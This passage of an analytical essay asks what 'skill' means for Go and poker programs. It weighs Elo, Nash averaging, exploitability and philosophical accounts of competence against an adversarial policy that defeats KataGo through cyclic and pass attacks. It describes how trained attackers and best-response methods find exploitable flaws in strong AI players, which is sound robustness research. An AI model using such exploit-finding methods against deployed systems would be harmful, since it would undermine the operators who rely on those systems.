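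The formula can also be used to estimate ratings from results. One of the KataGo researchers used it this way to calculate a professional-level rating for the adversary from its games against ELF OpenGo. A win rate of 3.5% means odds of 0.035 to 0.965, or about 0.036. The base-10 logarithm of 0.036 is about −1.44, and multiplying by 400 gives −576. A player with this win rate against an opponent rated 3828 should therefore be rated about 3250.

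The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, so if it played nobody else, its rating would settle about 604 points above KataGo's. In games against the public, it earned a beginner's grade. Each calculation is correct, but no single rating can fit all these results.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the exact condition under which Elo ratings can fit. For any three players A, B and C, the logarithms of the odds must satisfy

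log odds(A beats B) + log odds(B beats C) + log odds(C beats A) = 0

If A is better than B and B is better than C, the terms for A against B and B against C are positive and the term for C against A is negative, so they can cancel. In a cycle, where each player is the favourite against the next, all three terms are positive and cannot sum to zero. Elo gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating and predicts that each will beat the others half the time, which is wrong for every pair.

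Go programs had formed a cycle like this well before the attack on KataGo. In DeepMind's published results, a version of AlphaGo with a value network won 70% of its games against a version with a policy network. The policy-network version won all its games against another program, Zen, which won 60% of its games against the value-network version. When Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to these three programs and five others, the ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings within this cycle.

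Their remedy, multidimensional Elo, gives each player two more numbers, a and b, that represent its style. It adds a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j to the rating difference between players *i* and *j*. This term changes sign when the players swap places, so it can favour A over B, B over C and C over A. With it, the predictions for the three pairings became 72%, 98% and 55%, with the right favourite in each. But the extra numbers help only when they can be estimated from games that reveal a cycle, and KataGo's record contained no such games before anyone had trained an adversary.

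### Which opponents to average over

An average also depends on the pool of opponents. Suppose that the adversary beats KataGo in 97% of games and loses to everyone else. If a share *s* of its games are against KataGo, its average score is 0.97 × *s*, so it has a winning record when *s* is above about 52%.

An imaginary tournament shows how this affects a ranking. Four players each play the others equally often, and every result is certain except the 97% one.

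| | Against adversary | Against KataGo | Against professional | Against amateur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | – | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0.97 |
| KataGo | 3% | – | 100% | 100% | 2.03 |
| Professional | 100% | 0% | – | 100% | 2.00 |
| Amateur | 100% | 0% | 0% | – | 1.00 |

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted total score equals the actual total. In a tournament like this one, Elo therefore ranks the players by total score, with KataGo first, then the professional, the amateur and the adversary. Most people would choose the same order, but the ratings' predictions for individual pairings are very inaccurate. KataGo's rating is only 6 points above the professional's and 204 above the adversary's. The formula gives KataGo a 51% chance against the professional, whom it always beats, and a 76% chance against the adversary, to which it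 nearly always loses.

Even the players' ranking can depend on who enters. If four copies of KataGo enter instead of one, and score 50% against one another, the adversary finishes first with 3.88 points from six games, although no player has become better or worse at Go. Each copy of KataGo has 3.53 points, the professional has 2 and the amateur has 1. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) makes the same point about rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always chooses rock can gain a high Elo rating if enough scissors players join.

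A defender of the second view can reply that a tournament full of KataGos is unrepresentative, and that the pool should consist of the opponents a player is likely to meet. If one opponent in a thousand used the cyclic attack and won 97% of the time, KataGo's average score would fall by only about a tenth of a percentage point. By this standard KataGo is easily superhuman on average, but that result depends on the pool. If a human champion wins 90% of games against ordinary opponents and every game against attackers, and KataGo beats all the ordinary opponents, KataGo's average stays above the champion's only until attackers make up about 9% of the pool. "Typically superhuman" is a safer description if it means that KataGo does better than the best humans against most opponents, because that would remain true until attackers made up half the pool.

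The share of opponents who use the attack can also change while the program stays the same. Once the adversary's games were public, any strong amateur could learn the cyclic attack from them. A frozen copy of KataGo would still choose its moves the same way, but its average results would get worse as the attack spread. Similarly, a human player whose rivals improve will lose rating points without playing any worse. So on this view, skill is relative to the current opponents, and measurements of it go out of date.

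Averaging over every possible policy would avoid this problem, but the result would hardly distinguish a beginner from a professional or KataGo. Czarnecki and colleagues calculate that even noughts and crosses has more than 10^567 strategies that behave differently, and most of them are nonsense. Nearly all possible Go policies would be so weak that all three players would beat them.

The choice of average matters even when there are no cycles. In *On the Limitations of Elo*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) describe three players with a clear order: the first beats both of the others, and the second beats the third. If the first player wins 55% of games against each opponent and the second wins 95% against the third, then over one game against each opponent the first expects 1.10 wins and the second 1.40. Elo therefore ranks the second player higher and wrongly makes that player the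 favourite against the first.

To fix this, Bertrand and colleagues give each player a second number, which they call consistency, that measures how reliably the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. With both numbers, they rank the three players correctly. Their example also shows that "strong against a range of opponents" is ambiguous. It could mean being the favourite against everyone or having the highest average score, and the same player may not do both.

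### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a way to evaluate players that would give the same result however many copies of a player the pool contained. They imagine two managers who each choose a team by assigning a probability to every player in the pool. Each manager draws one player according to those probabilities, and the two players meet. A team is in equilibrium if no other team does better than even against it on average. If several teams qualify, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly. A player's Nash average is its expected result against the equilibrium team.

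Their own version measures results in log odds, which are infinite when a win is certain. For the imaginary tournament it is easier to use the probability of winning minus one half. The adversary then scores +0.47 against KataGo and −0.5 against the professional. Let a, k and p be the probabilities of the adversary, KataGo and the professional in the equilibrium team. None of the three can do better than zero against this team, or a manager would gain by picking that player every time, and they all score exactly zero when

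- 0.47k − 0.5p = 0 (the adversary)
- 0.5p − 0.47a = 0 (KataGo)
- 0.5a − 0.5k = 0 (the professional)

Since the probabilities sum to one, the team is 34% adversary, 34% KataGo and 32% professional. The amateur scores 0.5a − 0.5k − 0.5p, or about −0.16, against this team, so it is not in the team. The adversary, KataGo and the professional therefore have equal Nash average ratings, and the amateur has a lower one, even though the amateur beats the adversary every time.

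The table compares this method with total scores in four different pools.

| Players in the pool | First by total score | First by Nash average |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, professional, amateur | KataGo | KataGo |
| Adversary, KataGo, professional, amateur | KataGo | Adversary, KataGo and professional level |
| The same, with four copies of KataGo | Adversary | Adversary, all four KataGos and professional level |
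| Adversary, KataGo, amateur | KataGo | All three level |

As intended, adding copies of KataGo does not change any player's Nash average. The four KataGos share the 34% that one KataGo had. But adding a new kind of player can change the scores, and the adversary brings KataGo down to the professional's level. When the professional is then removed, the amateur draws level with KataGo, because the equilibrium team must include a player who can beat the adversary and only the amateur still can. In the first pool, the equilibrium team consists of KataGo alone. The professional and the amateur always lose to KataGo, so both have a Nash average of −0.5 and the method does not distinguish between them.

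Small changes in the results can also cause large changes in the scores, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. If the adversary beat KataGo in 51% of games instead of 97%, it would still be level with KataGo and the professional. At 49%, KataGo would be alone in first place and the professional would drop to −0.5. In practice, the adversary wins less often as KataGo searches more. If a long enough search took the adversary's win rate below 50%, the professional's Nash average would suffer the same drop even though the professional played no differently.

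These results make Nash averaging a poor definition of being good at Go. It identifies the players a team needs so that no other team can beat it, and a very weak player can be necessary because of one useful result. Balduzzi and colleagues call the method "a harsh master" and warn that users may have good reason to disagree with the weights it assigns. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that a method that ignores copies gives users no way to make some tests count more than others. This objection also applies to opponents. If thousands of people play like the amateur and only one program plays like the adversary, anyone predicting KataGo's next result needs to take those numbers into account.

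Still, Nash averaging can show when a player's high average depends on the choice of tests. Balduzzi and colleagues applied a version of it to 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari video games, treating each game as an opponent. The human tied with the best programs. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that the programs had seemed better than humans because the collection had too many games that suited programs and too few that tested specifically human skills. Similarly, KataGo ranks above the professional only if opponents who play ordinary Go get most of the weight. That weighting is right for many purposes, but anyone who calls KataGo superhuman on average is assuming it.

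### Do cycles fade as players get stronger?

The choice of pool would matter less if cycles were rare among strong players, because any reasonable pool would then rank them in much the same order. The spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues predicts this for games that people enjoy, in which players improve with practice and various styles can work.

To test this, Czarnecki and colleagues needed players of every strength. For most of their nine games, they built about 1,000 players by taking standard search programs and varying how far they looked ahead and the random numbers they used, and they included programs that tried to lose. They then played the programs against each other and sorted them into clusters. The first cluster was the equilibrium team for the whole pool. They removed those players, made the equilibrium team for the rest the next cluster, and repeated this until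 no players were left. A large cluster means that many players of similar standing counter one another. The clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the weakest and strongest players. In Blotto, a game that theorists study but people rarely play for fun, the clusters kept growing as the players got stronger.

The Go results are weak evidence about programs like KataGo. The board had only 3×3 points, while the cyclic attack works only on boards of 12×12 or larger. The players also differed only in how they searched and in their random numbers, and nobody had trained any of them to beat a particular opponent. Such a sample could show whether ordinary players of different strengths form cycles, but was unlikely to contain anything like the adversary.

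Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in more than a billion games between people on two online chess servers. They divided the players into narrow rating bands, treated each band as a single strategy, and calculated how each band scored against every other. They then measured non-transitivity in two ways, by sorting the bands into clusters and by counting the rock-paper-scissors cycles among them. Both measures peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 and fell on either side, with similar results across years and servers. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern for human players of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

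Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that these cycles help explain why many players get stuck between 1300 and 1700, since they would have to learn to deal with many different styles to improve. However, a rating band mixes the styles of everyone in it, so it is not really a strategy. The method could also produce part of the spinning-top shape by itself. Where the sample had no games between two bands, they filled in the result that Elo would predict, and Elo predictions can never form a cycle. Missing results are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players. The peak in cycles also falls at the ratings where most players are, so it may partly reflect the amount of data.

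Bertrand and colleagues studied individual players instead of bands, using 4.7 million online chess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results was a perfect order with no cycles. Tournament results from the video game *StarCraft II* were less orderly, even for pairs who had met more than 200 times, though Bertrand and colleagues still class that game as transitive. The chess result is better evidence that cycles matter little among strong human players. However, it covers only people who play each other often, and the method looks for the largest pattern in the data, so it could miss smaller cycles.

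Wang and colleagues present their attack as evidence against the spinning-top account, which implies that comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. Czarnecki and colleagues have two possible replies. They never claimed that cycles disappear completely below perfect play, and they found some near the top even on the 3×3 board. They could also say that KataGo is still far from perfect play. This may be true, since nobody knows how far away it is, but it makes the account much less reassuring. If a program can be far better than any human and still be at a level where cycles are common, becoming superhuman doesn't protect it from them.

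A deeper problem is that the adversary has no clear height on the spinning top. It has the lowest total score in the four-player tournament, which would put it at the bottom, but it belongs to the first cluster, along with KataGo and the professional, which would put it at the top. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that, in any game of the kind they study, an earlier cluster at least breaks even against a later one when each side picks its best team. The adversary does not contradict this theorem, since the first cluster as a whole still beats the amateur. But it does challenge the idea that one measure of height can stand for general skill.

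Czarnecki and colleagues also show that a program that trains against every member of a cluster and learns to beat them all must belong to a higher one. In simple experiments with their sampled players, training against a small group led to cycles, but training against a large enough group nearly always reached the strongest player. They expected the necessary group to shrink as players improve, so a program that starts with good search and a suitable network might need little variety among its opponents. KataGo became extremely strong by training against itself, which fits this expectation. But its opponents evidently did not include any that played the cyclic attack well, and the result for clusters doesn't guarantee wins against opponents missing from the training group.

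The human data and the attack on KataGo are compatible. The chess players in these studies were mostly trying to play well against whoever they met, and such players seem to fall into a fairly stable order, especially at the top. The adversary's training did not reward it for learning anything that would help against opponents other than KataGo. A rating earned against people is a good guide to results against other people, but a poor one to results against a program trained to beat that particular player.

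## Third view: skill is being hard for anyone to beat

Perfect play in a zero-sum game guarantees a certain result against every possible opponent. On the third view, a player's skill is how close it comes to that result against whichever opponent is worst for it. Skill in this sense changes only when the player does, whereas a rating goes out of date when opponents learn something new. It can also be defined without choosing which opponents to include or how to weight them.

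Suppose a sponsor offered a prize for beating a frozen copy of KataGo and let people enter as often as they liked. KataGo's excellent average results wouldn't protect the sponsor, because the first strong amateur to study the adversary's games would win the prize and could win it again. The adversary would be an even worse choice, since most amateurs beat it. The third view judges skill in general the way the sponsor would have to, by how hard a program is for anyone to beat. By that standard, neither program is good at Go.

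### The claim that no Go program is superhuman

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* applies a version of this standard when it denies that KataGo is superhuman. It suggests talking about Go the way people talk about *StarCraft*, where nobody assumes that programs have surpassed humans.

The title covers all Go programs. One reader objected that the evidence concerned only KataGo, but withdrew the objection after Wang's team pointed to Pelrine's win over Leela Zero and to a video in which two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, also misjudged rings. Wu added that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero's design, all badly misjudged the ring positions he tried on them. A program that misjudges a test position may still avoid it in a game, as the team pointed out, so the "probably" in the title is fair.

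The post's standard is less demanding than perfect play because it counts only human opponents. A program that lost to other programs but never to a person would still meet it. KataGo seemed to meet it until 2022, but on the worst-case view the label "superhuman" was already wrong, although nobody knew it.

### Exploitability

Let w(A, B) be the percentage of games that A wins against B when they alternate colours. Since perfect play always wins with one of the two colours, a perfect player gets at least 50% against anyone. In these units,

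exploitability(A) = 50 − min over B of w(A, B)

It runs from 0 for perfect play to 50 for a player that some opponent beats every time.

Milec, Samothrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)*, give the general form of this measure for two-player zero-sum games. They add up what a best response would win in each of the two seats. The total is zero when the policies form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In small games a computer can find this total exactly by working backwards from every possible ending, but Go has far too many positions for that. The smallest game they use, a three-card poker variant, has only 55.

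But the adversary's results give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. At 4,096 visits, KataGo won 2.7% of 1,000 games against the adversary, so its exploitability is at least 50 − 2.7 = 47.3 points out of a possible 50, with a sampling error of about a point. The same calculation gives lower bounds of 50 points for KataGo without search, 32 at 1 million visits and 22 at 10 million, although the last two figures come from only 50 games each.

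These are lower bounds because a best response, by definition, does at least as well as any opponent anyone has tried. The drop from 47 points to 22 therefore doesn't show that KataGo gets closer to perfect play with a longer search. The adversary never trained against more than 131,072 visits, and one that did might win more. An attacker that wins less than half its games gives no useful bound, since we already know exploitability can't be negative. The adversary's 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo falls in this range, but it is still good evidence of a flaw, because such a weak player should win no games.

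### Learning a best response

Timbers and colleagues developed a general method for finding such opponents, called approximate best response, at about the same time as Wang's team. The method freezes one player's policy, which turns the game into a one-player problem where the frozen program's replies are part of the environment. An ordinary learning algorithm can then improve by trial and error, and the best policy it could reach is an exact best response.

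The method's training and search are much like those of Wang's adversary, which is in effect an approximate best response to KataGo. In card games, where some cards are hidden, the method also calculates how likely each hand is given the opponent's moves, and samples hands from those probabilities.

Timbers and colleagues first checked the method on games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Against nearly perfect policies that still had weaknesses, it found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the true value.

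Timbers and colleagues attacked two Go versions of AlphaZero that had learned to evaluate positions from slightly different training signals. The first version won only 23% of its games against the second, but it lost only about 20% of its games to its attacker, while the second lost about 40%. They conclude that a developer who compares two programs only by playing them against each other may pick the more vulnerable one. The same trade-off comes up when developers harden Go networks against attack. However, these results don't strictly establish exploitability, because both versions still won more than half their games against their attackers.

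The attackers then trained in stages against AlphaZero, starting at one simulation per move and working up to 800. Timbers and colleagues report a win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published curves as showing 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits, which would make the lower bounds 40 and 15 points. The programs under attack had not changed, so the increase from a bound of zero came entirely from better attackers.

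### Poker

Poker researchers have taken this idea furthest, because they can calculate the worst case in one popular form of the game. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) treat worst-case performance as one of the fundamental criteria for judging an AI technique. Finding a best response normally means going through the whole tree of possible games. They developed a method that can often avoid this and splits the work among many processors.

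The method worked for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points. The program Polaris had beaten professionals at it in 2008. According to lecture slides from Swarthmore College, a best response would win roughly a quarter of a big bet per game from Polaris. A big bet is two big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand), so Polaris would lose about half a big blind per hand. If the slides mean a big blind rather than a big bet, it would lose about a quarter of a big blind. A player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds on average, one when posting the big blind and a half when posting the small one. On either reading, Polaris was better than a player who always folds, but far from perfect.

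Measuring the gap helped researchers close it. In 2015 the program Cepheus essentially solved the game. Its strategy fills 11 terabytes and took more than 900 processor-years to compute. So at least one game that people play seriously has a program that almost fully meets the third view's standard.

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any number of their chips, and the two-player version used in competitions can have more than 10^160 decision points. Nobody can calculate an exact best response to a program that plays it. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) proposed local best response, a substitute that takes little computation. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands the opponent might hold. After each of the opponent's moves, it multiplies every hand's probability by the chance that the opponent's program would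 make that move with that hand, then rescales the results to sum to one.

To choose its own move, local best response assumes that the opponent may fold at once, but that otherwise nobody bets again before the cards are shown. The value of betting *a* chips is then

f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × (owed + a)]

where f is the chance that the opponent folds, w is the chance of winning against the hands that don't fold, and "owed" is the amount needed to stay in before the bet. Suppose that the pot holds 10 chips, nothing is owed, and the player has a 30% chance of winning. Checking is worth 3 chips. If a bet of 10 makes the opponent fold half the time and leaves a 25% chance of winning otherwise, it is worth 5 + 0.5 × (5 − 7.5), or 3.75 chips. Against an opponent who folds this often, betting with a weak hand pays.

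Since local best response plays legal poker, it can't win more on average than a true best response would. Lisý and Bowling ran it against four programs from the annual computer poker competitions. The table shows the most it won from each program under any setting they tried.

| Player | Loss in big blinds per hand |
|---|---|
| Folding every hand | 0.75 |
| Act1 (2016) | at least 3.3 |
| Slumbot (2016) | at least 4.0 |
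| Hyperborean (2014) | at least 4.8 |
| Hyperborean (2013) | at least 5.1 |

Every program would lose more than four times as much to its worst opponent as it would by folding every hand. Less than 0.024 big blinds per hand had separated the top three programs in their 2016 matches against each other. The competition results did not reveal this weakness, which was more than a hundred times larger than those differences. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition but lost more than Act1 did to local best response, so the two rankings also differed.

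To make the game small enough to compute, the programs' developers had grouped similar hands together, so the programs played different hands as if they were the same. Much of the damage came from this shortcut, because local best response uses the exact cards. It could win heavily with bet sizes the programs were built to handle, so it didn't depend on unusual bets.

The lower bound from this method can be far below what a best response would win. Against a player who always calls, a best response waits until all the cards are out and then bets everything whenever it is the favourite. With stacks of 200 big blinds, this wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won nothing when it could only fold or call, 34 when it could also bet, and 49 when it had to wait for the third betting round before betting. Another program beat local best response by 0.54 big blinds per hand when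 both used a small set of bet sizes, although an exact calculation showed that a best response with the same bets would have won 0.09. With more bet sizes, local best response won 2.4 big blinds per hand against the same program.

Approximate best response needs less poker-specific tuning than local best response, but it won less from a reconstruction of Slumbot. It won 1.26 big blinds per hand, less than a third of the best result for local best response. Nobody has an equivalent of these poker shortcuts for Go, so a failed attack on a Go program is weak evidence that the program is safe.

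### One mistake is enough

The results in the poker table are awkward for the third view. Someone who folds every hand is less exploitable than any of the four programs, but loses to all of them and to almost anyone else. The third view would rank that person as the best poker player of the five, which is unreasonable.

The problem is worse in Go. A deterministic Go program always plays the same move in the same position. With the colour that loses under perfect play, it loses to a perfect opponent whatever it does. With the other colour, it starts from a winning position but keeps the win only if it answers correctly in every position the opponent can steer it into. If it plays a losing move in even one of them, the best opponent against it can steer the game there and win every time. Its exploitability must therefore be either 0 or 50. A deterministic version of KataGo would almost certainly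 score 50, and so would a program that could do little more than play legal moves.

The measured figures are nearly as close. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a player that chose its Go moves at random. The attacker won every game, so the random player has an exploitability of 50 points. KataGo's is at least 47.3. By the third view's measure, then, the strongest public Go program of its day is at most 2.7 points better than a player that moves at random.

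Real programs and people are not completely deterministic, but this measure still can't distinguish between them unless they are nearly perfect. A player with a 5% chance of throwing away the win on each of 100 moves will get through the whole game safely about 0.6% of the time. At 1% per move, the figure rises to 37%, and at 0.1% it is 90%. A best response lowers these odds further by choosing the positions where mistakes are most likely.

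This is less of a problem in poker, because players win and lose different amounts, so a small mistake usually loses little. Milec and colleagues likewise use exploitability for card and dice games, but ratings for board games such as Othello and Hex. A finer measure for Go might be the number of handicap stones a best response could give and still win. KataGo would still do badly on this measure, since Pelrine beat a KataGo-based bot after giving it nine stones.

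Human champions do no better on this measure. The professionals who lost every game to ELF OpenGo also have an exploitability of about 50 points. So KataGo's exploitability can't support the claim that it falls short of humans. The post bases that claim on KataGo's losses to people who know its weakness, but there is no corresponding test of the people.

A defender of the post could answer that champions lose to ELF OpenGo because it plays better Go than they do, whereas KataGo loses to a player that a novice can beat. That difference is real, but exploitability doesn't measure it, since a best response may win by playing brilliantly or by setting one silly trap. Nobody has searched a champion for such traps the way Wang's team searched KataGo. If someone could copy Shin Jinseo at one moment and restart the copy after every game, the same kind of training might well find one. The post's writer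 doubted this. He expected that any flaws found this way in Carlsen's chess could be exploited only by a player nearly as strong as Carlsen. Nobody can run the experiment, so we don't know how KataGo's worst case compares with a champion's.

### Counting the cost of an exploit

The natural reply is to limit the search for weaknesses. Any imperfect player has one, so players should be judged by how much work it takes to find it. In Leduc, a poker game with six cards, Timbers and colleagues compared a policy that always folds with one produced by a few rounds of a standard solving algorithm. The policies' exploitabilities were almost identical, at 1 and 1.01, but the attacker's progress during training showed that the second was harder to exploit.

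Ranking Go players by the effort needed to beat them restores much of the ordinary ranking. A club player can beat a beginner without any special preparation. The pass attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after about 20 days of training on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The cyclic attack, which also works when KataGo uses long searches, took over a hundred times as much compute as the pass attack.

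The attacker's budget is hard to choose. With no budget, nobody can find a weakness in any player, and with an unlimited one, nearly every player is back at 50 points. The ranking of two programs could also reverse as the budget grows, if one has an easily found flaw that loses it a few games and the other has a flaw that is harder to find but loses it every game. Formal definitions that limit the attacker's computation have to deal with these problems.

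Finding an exploit also takes far more effort than using it. The cyclic attack took a long training run to discover, but Pelrine needed only the game records to use it. If we measure the effort an opponent needs today, skill again depends on what opponents happen to know, which the third view was meant to avoid. If we instead measure the effort of discovering the attack from scratch, KataGo's score doesn't change, but the sponsor of the prize can no longer use it to judge whether the money is safe.

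How hard a program is to beat also depends on attackers' access to it. Timbers and colleagues suggest that developers might reasonably give more weight to ordinary results if attackers can't probe a program freely. That is sensible advice about risk, but keeping a program on a private server instead of everyone's computer makes it harder to exploit without changing how it plays Go.

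## Fourth view: skill is understanding the game

On the fourth view, a good player wins by understanding what decides games, such as how many liberties a group has and whether it can make two eyes. Moving KataGo to a private server would protect its record without changing its understanding of Go, so by this standard it would not make KataGo a better player. Results are evidence of skill, but they can mislead, just as a student can get high exam marks by stealing the answers.

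For example, in a capturing race where neither group has an eye and they share no liberties, a group with 21 liberties beats one with 20, whoever moves next. A player who knows this can count liberties instead of looking about 40 moves ahead. KataGo looks at far more positions than any person could, yet when a ring is involved, even a billion visits may not be enough.

On this view the adversary is bad at Go, because it has little knowledge of the game and wins by exploiting KataGo's ignorance of rings. KataGo is good at most of the game but has a gap in its understanding of one of the basics. Many people would agree. But it is hard to explain what understanding is and how to tell whether a program has it.

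### Knowing how to play

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that people act intelligently by first considering truths and then applying them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains, he thought this idea leads to a regress. People can consider a truth well or badly. If every intelligent act required considering a truth first, considering that truth intelligently would require considering another, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle also remarked that no set of truths would turn a stupid player into a clever one as soon as he heard them. Go beginners, for example, can recite the rule about two eyes within minutes but still lose groups for months.

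Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disagree with Ryle. They hold that knowing how to do something means knowing that a certain method is a way to do it. The obvious objection is that a non-swimmer can watch a swimmer, learn from an instructor that this is a way to swim, and still sink. Philosophers on their side often reply that the learner has to grasp the method practically. One of them, Carlotta Pavese, compares this practical grasp to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest steps that a system can carry out.

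So KataGo's inability to explain what a liberty is need not count against it. Ryle thought players show that they know a rule by what they do, and KataGo acts correctly on the number of liberties in nearly every position. He also thought that know-how comes in degrees, whereas a person either knows a fact or doesn't. On his view, we can therefore say that KataGo partly knows how to tell whether a group is safe.

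Ryle is hard to cite, though, in support of the view that understanding is something hidden behind the moves. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney warns that recent philosophers misread him when they treat know-how as an inner state that causes good performance. She says people who have mastered a skill can act without consulting instructions while staying alert to their own errors. Bäckström and Gustafsson likewise stress that Ryle saw skill and mere habit as different in kind.

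KataGo's search often corrects its network's first choice of move, which resembles the alertness Tanney describes. But when a ring is running out of liberties, KataGo keeps playing the relaxed moves of a player who is far ahead, in game after game, which looks more like habit.

### Winning through competence

If understanding shows in what a player does, we need to know what the player would do in other circumstances, not just what it did in one game. *Agents' Abilities* (Jaster, 2020) similarly argues that an agent has an ability if it would succeed in a sufficient proportion of possible situations. On this account, the adversary has the ability to beat KataGo but lacks the ability to win at Go in general. This is close to the second view, and we still have to decide which situations to include. But it can cover positions as well as opponents, including positions that rarely come up.

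Mandelkern points out a conflict in how we think about ability. Doing something seems to show that a person can do it, but ability also seems to require control, which people lack when they succeed by a fluke. The adversary wins too regularly for its wins to be flukes, so if something is wrong with them, it must be something other than luck.

Ernest Sosa's work on knowledge offers a finer distinction. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Explanations* illustrates two of his terms with an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, and adroit if it manifests the archer's competence. In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview With Ernest Sosa* (Marshall 2016), Sosa adds a third term, "apt", for an attempt whose success manifests competence. If one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit, but not apt.

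The adversary's win is apt as an attempt to beat KataGo, because it wins with a trap it has learned to set. Whether the win also counts as an achievement at Go depends on how far the adversary's competence extends. Sosa points out that competence has breadth as well as reliability. An archer who shot only at targets a foot away would hardly ever miss, but would not be an impressive archer. The adversary is similar, because its competence covers only KataGo and a few other opponents with the same weakness.

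People who have learned the exploit are harder to judge. Sosa quotes Aristotle's remark that someone can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or under another person's supervision. A proficient speaker produces it from his own knowledge of grammar. Someone who merely relayed the adversary's moves would be playing under supervision, so a win would not be evidence of that person's skill. Pelrine studied the game records and then played alone, so his wins manifest his own competence.

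The intermediate case is a person who follows the recipe in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, which sets out much the same plan in a few steps. Following instructions takes skill too, as Tanney notes in explaining Ryle. One instruction is not to let the program's stones break out, and only someone who already plays reasonably well can judge whether they will. A win by this method is therefore partly the player's achievement and partly the result of KataGo's flaw.

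The flaw contributed much more to Pelrine's win in the nine-stone game. That win shows he is competent at beating these programs, but not that he could give nine stones to anyone who understood what he was doing.

For Sosa, the best kind of performance also takes competence at judging one's own chances. He imagines a huntress, Diana, who takes a long shot in the dark while drunk and hits. The shot may show great skill with the bow, but she chose it badly, because she was in no position to expect success. KataGo usually judges its chances well, but its estimated chance of winning stays high when a ring of its stones is about to be captured. A person unsure about a large group would stop and count, but nothing in KataGo's estimate indicates a need to check.

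### Missing knowledge or a limit on using it?

KataGo's defenders could reply that it may know more than its play shows. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, or what a system knows, from performance, or what it does. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who knows the past tense of "swim" but accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". Similarly, babies drop their toys because they can't control their hands, but they do know that objects fall, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface.

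Firestone argues that a fair comparison between humans and machines has to allow for such limits, and he draws three guidelines from research on image recognition:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool networks that viewed them through a model of the human eye. The same pictures fooled people who saw them briefly.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** Zhou and Firestone showed people meaningless patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects. When people had to choose from the network's own labels, they agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
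- **Fit the task to each.** People can recognise an object from a small fragment of a picture until the fragment shrinks past a critical size, and then they suddenly fail. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but Funke and colleagues found the same sudden drop when they used fragments selected for networks.

These guidelines help distinguish KataGo's two weaknesses. The pass attack works only because the computer rules count hopeless stones that human players would agree to remove, so it is poor evidence that KataGo can't tell living groups from dead ones. Passing early is still an error, because KataGo trained under those rules.

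The cyclic attack is different, because capturing the ring wins the game under human rules too. Limiting KataGo to as much search as a human can do would only make it play worse. KataGo might compare better if the humans were limited instead, because strong players who saw a ring position for only half a second might misjudge it too, and a single pass through the network is something like a glance. But people can look again and count, and KataGo still loses when its search runs the network many thousands of times.

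Firestone also describes a failure that remained when networks and people were compared fairly. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to tell whether two shapes were the same, and all of them did little or no better than guessing. People learned one version of the task from six examples, while the best network had not learned it after a million.

KataGo's failure with rings is less complete, since a longer search often finds the move that saves the stones. But the search probably finds it by following lines of play until it reaches the capture. Someone who had counted the liberties would have known of the danger much earlier. The failure therefore looks like a lack of competence, though only in one narrow part of the game.

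### Did KataGo learn what a liberty is?

In the 2023 post, the attack is most interesting for what it implies about concepts. Go has few concepts, and much of the writer's own progress had come from learning to recognise liberties, living groups and dead ones. The writer had been certain that AlphaGo and its successors would have learned these concepts soundly. The post argues that KataGo instead learned something very similar to them, which worked throughout its training and then failed under attack.

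The post treats this as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that some concepts fit the world so well that any capable learner will arrive at them. One reader thought the evidence was strong, because liberties are a very clear concept in a game with very simple rules, and at least one powerful learner had still learned a different concept that almost always matches the real one.

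Wu replied that two simple concepts fit the data. One is the number of different empty points next to a group. The other, which he suspects KataGo learned, is a running total that passes from stone to stone and can count the same points repeatedly when the stones form a ring. The first is more elegant, but the second takes less memory to compute. The difference hardly ever matters in ordinary games. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise in fewer than one game in a thousand, and a notable case occurs in top professional play only every few years.

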